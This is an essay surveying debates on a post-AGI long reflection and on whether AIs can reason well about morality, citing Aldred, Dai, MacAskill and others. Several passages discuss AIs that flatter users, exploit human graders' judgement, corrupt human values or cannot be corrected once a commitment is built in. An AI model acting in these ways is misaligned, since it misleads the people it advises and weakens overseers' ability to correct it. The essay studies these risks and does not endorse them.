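Suppose the United States expects to build superintelligence first. It promises to share power and respect other countries' sovereignty, partly because this seems right and partly to give rivals less reason to race and cut corners on safety. But once it has superintelligence, other countries may be unable to hold it to the promise, and they know this in advance. Aldred, adapting a question from MacAskill, calls this the issue of credible compliance. He found no work on it, though some of the most closely related research was on the Windfall Clause, a proposal for distributing the profits of AGI for the good of society.

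One option Aldred considers is to build the promise into the AI. Developers might be able to show rivals an AI's code, whereas politicians have no comparable way to prove that they will keep their word. The leading company would give its most advanced model a commitment to share power and then let other countries inspect the model. He expects building in such a commitment to be technically hard. The other countries would also need to know that the model they inspected was the one in use.

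The commitment is only credible if the people behind the AI cannot override it. This conflicts with corrigibility, which means letting people correct an AI or shut it down, and which many safety researchers want AIs to have. If the leading country can retrain the AI next year, its rivals still have to rely on its promise. If it cannot, nobody can fix a mistake the developers made in the commitment. Aldred says this tension may make the whole approach unworkable. Allowing changes only when several countries agree might help, but those countries would first have to set up a joint authority that they all trusted.

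### Building the institutions

Aldred suggests studying how people created the US Constitution, the United Nations and treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, including how they settled the details and how long it took. This could show how soon work on a long reflection needs to start, given when AGI might arrive. He also thinks bodies proposed for reducing catastrophic AI risk, such as a multinational consortium to develop AGI, might later support a democratic reflection.

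Dai asked him to add failed attempts to build or reform institutions, since successes alone could give a skewed picture, but had no readings to suggest. This is a good request, because someone who studies only signed treaties cannot tell how often similar negotiations collapse. Dai also remarked that most people could not fully understand many of the topics on the list, perhaps even with AI help. That would be a problem for a reflection meant to be democratic, because people might vote on questions they could not follow.

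Another reader, mic, asked whether anything had been written on how a long reflection could be "realistically and concretely achieved". Nobody in the thread answered. The closest item on the list is probably Yannick Muehlhaeuser's *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023), which has sections on who would oppose one, how to coordinate it and when to stop.

Forecasters think a long reflection is unlikely to be under way soon after AGI. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that Aldred announced that July, includes one on whether a long reflection will be under way five years after AGI arrives. In early November 2025 the forecast was 5%, from 31 people. Both this forecast and one of 1.8% for human extinction by the same point appeared alongside Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024). The forecast risk of extinction is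 too small to explain the low figure. Aldred had cautioned that for some long-term questions, readers should examine the forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight. The forecast is also hard to apply to the shortest version of the idea, since a reflection lasting weeks could end long before the five years were up.

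## Whether AI should be trusted with moral questions

A reflection lasting only weeks would have to leave most of the thinking to AIs, and even a slow one would probably use them as advisers. A lot therefore depends on whether AIs can reason well about morality and whether anyone could tell if they did.

### How an obedient AI can still go wrong

An intent-aligned AI carries out mistaken values as readily as good ones. If a government wrongly believes that digital workers cannot suffer, a more capable AI will help it do more harm.

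The government could ask for moral advice first, but an AI can give bad advice while trying to help. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Dai also mentions reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to strengthen users' delusions. He worries that AIs will get better at convincing people that their bad ideas are good than at making real progress.

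Keeping the power to correct an AI does not solve this, because people must still be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain about 59,000 arguments. Nobody knows how much of the tree we must explore to settle a question, and philosophers who have read the same part of it often disagree. AIs could explore far more of the tree, but they might choose the wrong branches, or write more than any human could read in time. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI decide.

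### Why philosophy is hard to train

AI philosophical competence is an AI's ability to reason well about philosophical questions, including new ones. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for several years that AIs may be worse at this than at other intellectual work because of the way companies train them.

Training an AI requires huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback. Developers can run a program the AI writes, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Developers can repeat these tests millions of times and reinforce whatever works. But no such test shows whether an argument about the moral status of digital minds is correct. Developers can pay philosophers to grade the AI's answers, but Dai points out that an AI may find it easier to exploit the graders' judgement than to make real progress.

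Humans have the same difficulty. Dai thinks his self-doubt comes mostly from his early work in cryptography, where someone could quickly find a clear flaw in an idea he had thought secure. Philosophers rarely get such clear refutations and could defend a mistaken view for a whole career.

A better understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems are solved and what counts as solving them, might give developers a target for training AI. Dai thinks reaching that understanding could take several decades at least, given the slow progress in comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

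If Dai is right, AIs will speed up science, technology and persuasion more than moral thinking. New inventions would then raise moral questions faster than people could answer them. He thinks AIs might even slow philosophy down by producing bad arguments that people find convincing. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he and Moorhouse discuss whether this gap between AIs' wisdom and technical ability is inevitable.

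There is also reason to expect AIs to make fast progress in philosophy, since it rarely requires experiments. Dai has noticed this and says he isn't sure what follows from it. The lack of experiments also makes philosophy hard to check, so AIs could go wrong just as quickly.

### Training without an answer key

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog makes the most detailed case for optimism. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans do, even if they never fully reach them.

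His main argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction, not for philosophical insight. We still ended up with general reasoning abilities, which he thinks have given us some philosophical knowledge. Developers who deliberately aim for good philosophical reasoning should be able to do better. But his argument assumes that philosophers have found the truth on some disputed questions, so the analogy won't be very reassuring to someone who doubts this.

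Bentham's Bulldog describes two training methods that might work. One is a ladder, in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can write, which seems true up to a point. But errors could build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, those standards would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations.

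The other method comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simple theories. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. This avoids the need for human graders, but two AIs could do equally well at physics and still disagree about whether happiness is all that matters. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions.

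He suggests trusting conclusions that different AIs and methods agree on. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had learned independently, since AIs that all learned from much the same human writing might share its mistakes.

An AI might also need to be conscious to understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs can learn human intuitions from human writing and that, if this is not enough, we should build conscious AIs to do the thinking. But we might misjudge the welfare of those AIs, which is one of the errors we wanted their help to avoid.

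### How good is AI judgement now?

Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below PhD students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that ChatGPT Pro had helped him enormously with formal philosophy, including mathematics beyond his training. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. MacAskill's experience supports part of this claim, but mistakes in philosophy are easiest to catch when the work is mathematical.

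Models' judgement on ethical questions is harder to measure because a test needs an agreed answer key, and experts disagree about many of the questions that matter most here.

### Aldred's comments on deferring to AI

Aldred, posting on LessWrong as _will_, has broadly endorsed an outline by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety. The idea is to build AIs trustworthy enough to defer to, and to delay AIs that are far more powerful. The trusted AIs could then help people decide what to do next.

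We can use an adviser's work without much trust if we can check it, but deferring to these AIs means accepting conclusions we can't check. The AIs would need to be both honest and good at philosophy, and Dai's argument suggests that developers may achieve honesty well before philosophical skill. Someone would also have to enforce the delay, possibly against companies or countries that expected to gain from ending it.

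### Three answers offered to MacAskill

The same choice came up on the EA Forum, in an exchange between Dai and MacAskill under MacAskill's essay urging effective altruists to work on the whole transition to a post-AGI society. A commenter listed three positions and asked MacAskill which, if any, he held. The commenter held none of them and agreed with Dai that the best course would be to pause AI development and use the time to enhance human intelligence.

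Someone could hold that a sane world would pause for decades but ours will not, so the best available option is to improve AIs' philosophical competence faster than their other abilities. On this view, relying on aligned AIs for answers has a real chance of ending in moral catastrophe, because they may unintentionally corrupt human values. The commenter left open whether "real" meant more than 10% or more than 50%.

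Another possible answer is that no such rescue is needed. If intent alignment goes well, everyone could have a share of the light cone to use as they liked, within obvious limits, and trade with people who had different values. People who give this answer doubt that aligned AIs would accidentally corrupt anyone, and are fairly confident in a theory such as idealising subjectivism, on which what is good depends on what people would want after ideal reflection. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a related hope, that humans could keep "flexible" influence over the future and decide later how to use it. But keeping that influence does not ensure that people will use it well, and MacAskill doubts that most people would converge on the right goals.

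The commenter's remaining option was to hand these questions over to AIs completely. If AIs can match the best human philosophers on familiar problems, there may be no reason to expect them to do worse than humans on unfamiliar ones. They would also think much faster, and the people in charge are not the best human philosophers. Someone who holds this view might say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already has better values and is better at philosophical reasoning than the US president or the general public.

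The comparison with real leaders is fair, but matching philosophers on familiar problems is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a human philosopher and an AI could agree on every question asked so far for different reasons and then disagree on a new one. The AI might be right in that disagreement if moral truth is independent of us, but if morality depends on what humans would endorse, the AI could be wrong simply because its conclusions differ from theirs. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* argues that AIs should do philosophy in ways we would endorse, which would reduce such disagreements if developers knew how to train for it.

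In his earlier messages in the exchange, MacAskill favours slowing an intelligence explosion and pausing at around human-level AI. He also wants developers to prepare AIs to work on these problems months sooner than they otherwise would, and important decision-makers to listen to the results. His position is close to the view that better AI philosophy is the practical option, except that he thinks a short pause could achieve a lot.

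### How much would a short pause help?

MacAskill argued that the value of a pause grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. If growth is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same value, so extending a pause from six months to a year gains as much as extending it from one decade to two. The shorter extension would also be far easier to get.

Dai replied that we may have to solve several problems before the future can be near its best. He compared the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the length of the pause in years, f can represent the chance of solving one problem, and f⁴ the chance of solving four independent ones.

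| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The first decade of a pause raises the chance of solving one problem twice as much as the second decade does, but the second decade adds slightly more to the chance of solving all four. Extending a pause from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four by only about one percentage point, while extending it from ten years to twenty raises it by 27 points.

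The formula is only an illustration, and its result depends on the assumption that all four solutions are needed. If three would secure most of the value, short pauses would look better. Dai also expects returns to rise for reasons the formula leaves out. People with enhanced intelligence could join the work during a long pause, and at some point humanity might understand enough to make much better decisions about AI.

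Another forum user suggested that a pause might do ten times as much good if it came when AIs could help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent and give researchers time to make later AIs better at philosophy. He conceded that if the world has the will for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

### What evidence would help

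The commenter listed several possible sources of the disagreement, including whether there is more than a 25% chance that the danger of well-meaning AIs corrupting human values is real and important. Researchers could randomly assign people to different AI advisers for a year, compare how their values changed, and then show each person the arguments their adviser had left out. If many people regretted their new values, Dai's worry would look stronger. Current reports of sycophancy are a warning, but we can't tell from them what much more capable advisers would do over decades.

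The commenter also asked whether giving the average person godlike powers, through an obedient superintelligence, would have at least a 25% chance of filling the universe with more or less random values. That could be nearly as bad as a takeover by misaligned AI. It would help to know whether people who start with similar values still agree after long deliberation, and whether the order in which they hear the arguments changes their conclusions.

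Surveys on this are less reliable than they seem. Dai came across survey results that appeared to show that a quarter of people in China think at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain. Results from three other countries were similar. He found this so extreme that he suspected a mix-up or careless answers. If the answers were sincere, they would be a strong argument against giving everyone a share of the universe to use as they like.

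A further question was whether AIs could carry out an idealised version of human reflection at least as well as humans could. Simulating ideal human deliberation perfectly would be sufficient but not necessary. Researchers could ask an AI to predict what a group will conclude after months of discussion, then compare the prediction with the group's actual conclusion. Success would show that the AI can predict ordinary deliberation, but nobody has an example of ideal deliberation to test it against.

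The remaining questions were how likely a pause is by default and how much campaigners could raise the chance. Dai thinks part of the obstacle is that many of the philosophical problems are "illegible", meaning decision-makers don't recognise them. He wants philosophers to start by explaining these problems to AI researchers, leaders and the public. He could name only one professional philosopher working directly on AI alignment, Amanda Askell, and compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. If officials and company leaders became more willing to slow down after hearing the problems explained, that would be evidence that his approach works.

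### Dai's fallback plan

The commenter also asked Dai what he would do if there were no pause and he had $1 billion to spend on AI labour at the critical time. Dai replied that it would depend on what the AIs were like, but that their strategic competence might matter even more than their philosophical competence. By strategy he mainly means the highest-level decisions, such as which problems humanity should work on. He has come to think that people are terrible at this. With a good enough AI, he could start by asking what questions he should ask it and whether the money had a better use.

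In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai adds that such AIs might realise that letting AIs keep improving themselves is too dangerous, and help humans arrange a pause. That would give people a way to succeed without first solving every philosophical problem. He warns that the plan could backfire if the AIs are not aligned.

Dai's own argument also raises a difficulty for the plan. He lists long-range strategy with philosophy among the subjects that lack quick, easily obtained feedback, so companies may find it as hard to train AI in strategy as in philosophy. An AI that gave confident but bad strategic advice could be more dangerous than one that gave none. Even if the advice were good, Dai points out that leaders might not think to ask for it or have any reason to trust it.

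Dai also worried that AIs entrusted with philosophy could give very different answers to different people. He wondered what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tells Musk about philosophy. MacAskill has a similar concern about partisan AI advisers that reinforce their users' views. Researchers could test for this now by asking a model the same moral questions through accounts with different political histories. Comparing models from rival companies would matter too, because somebody would have to choose which models to entrust with philosophy.
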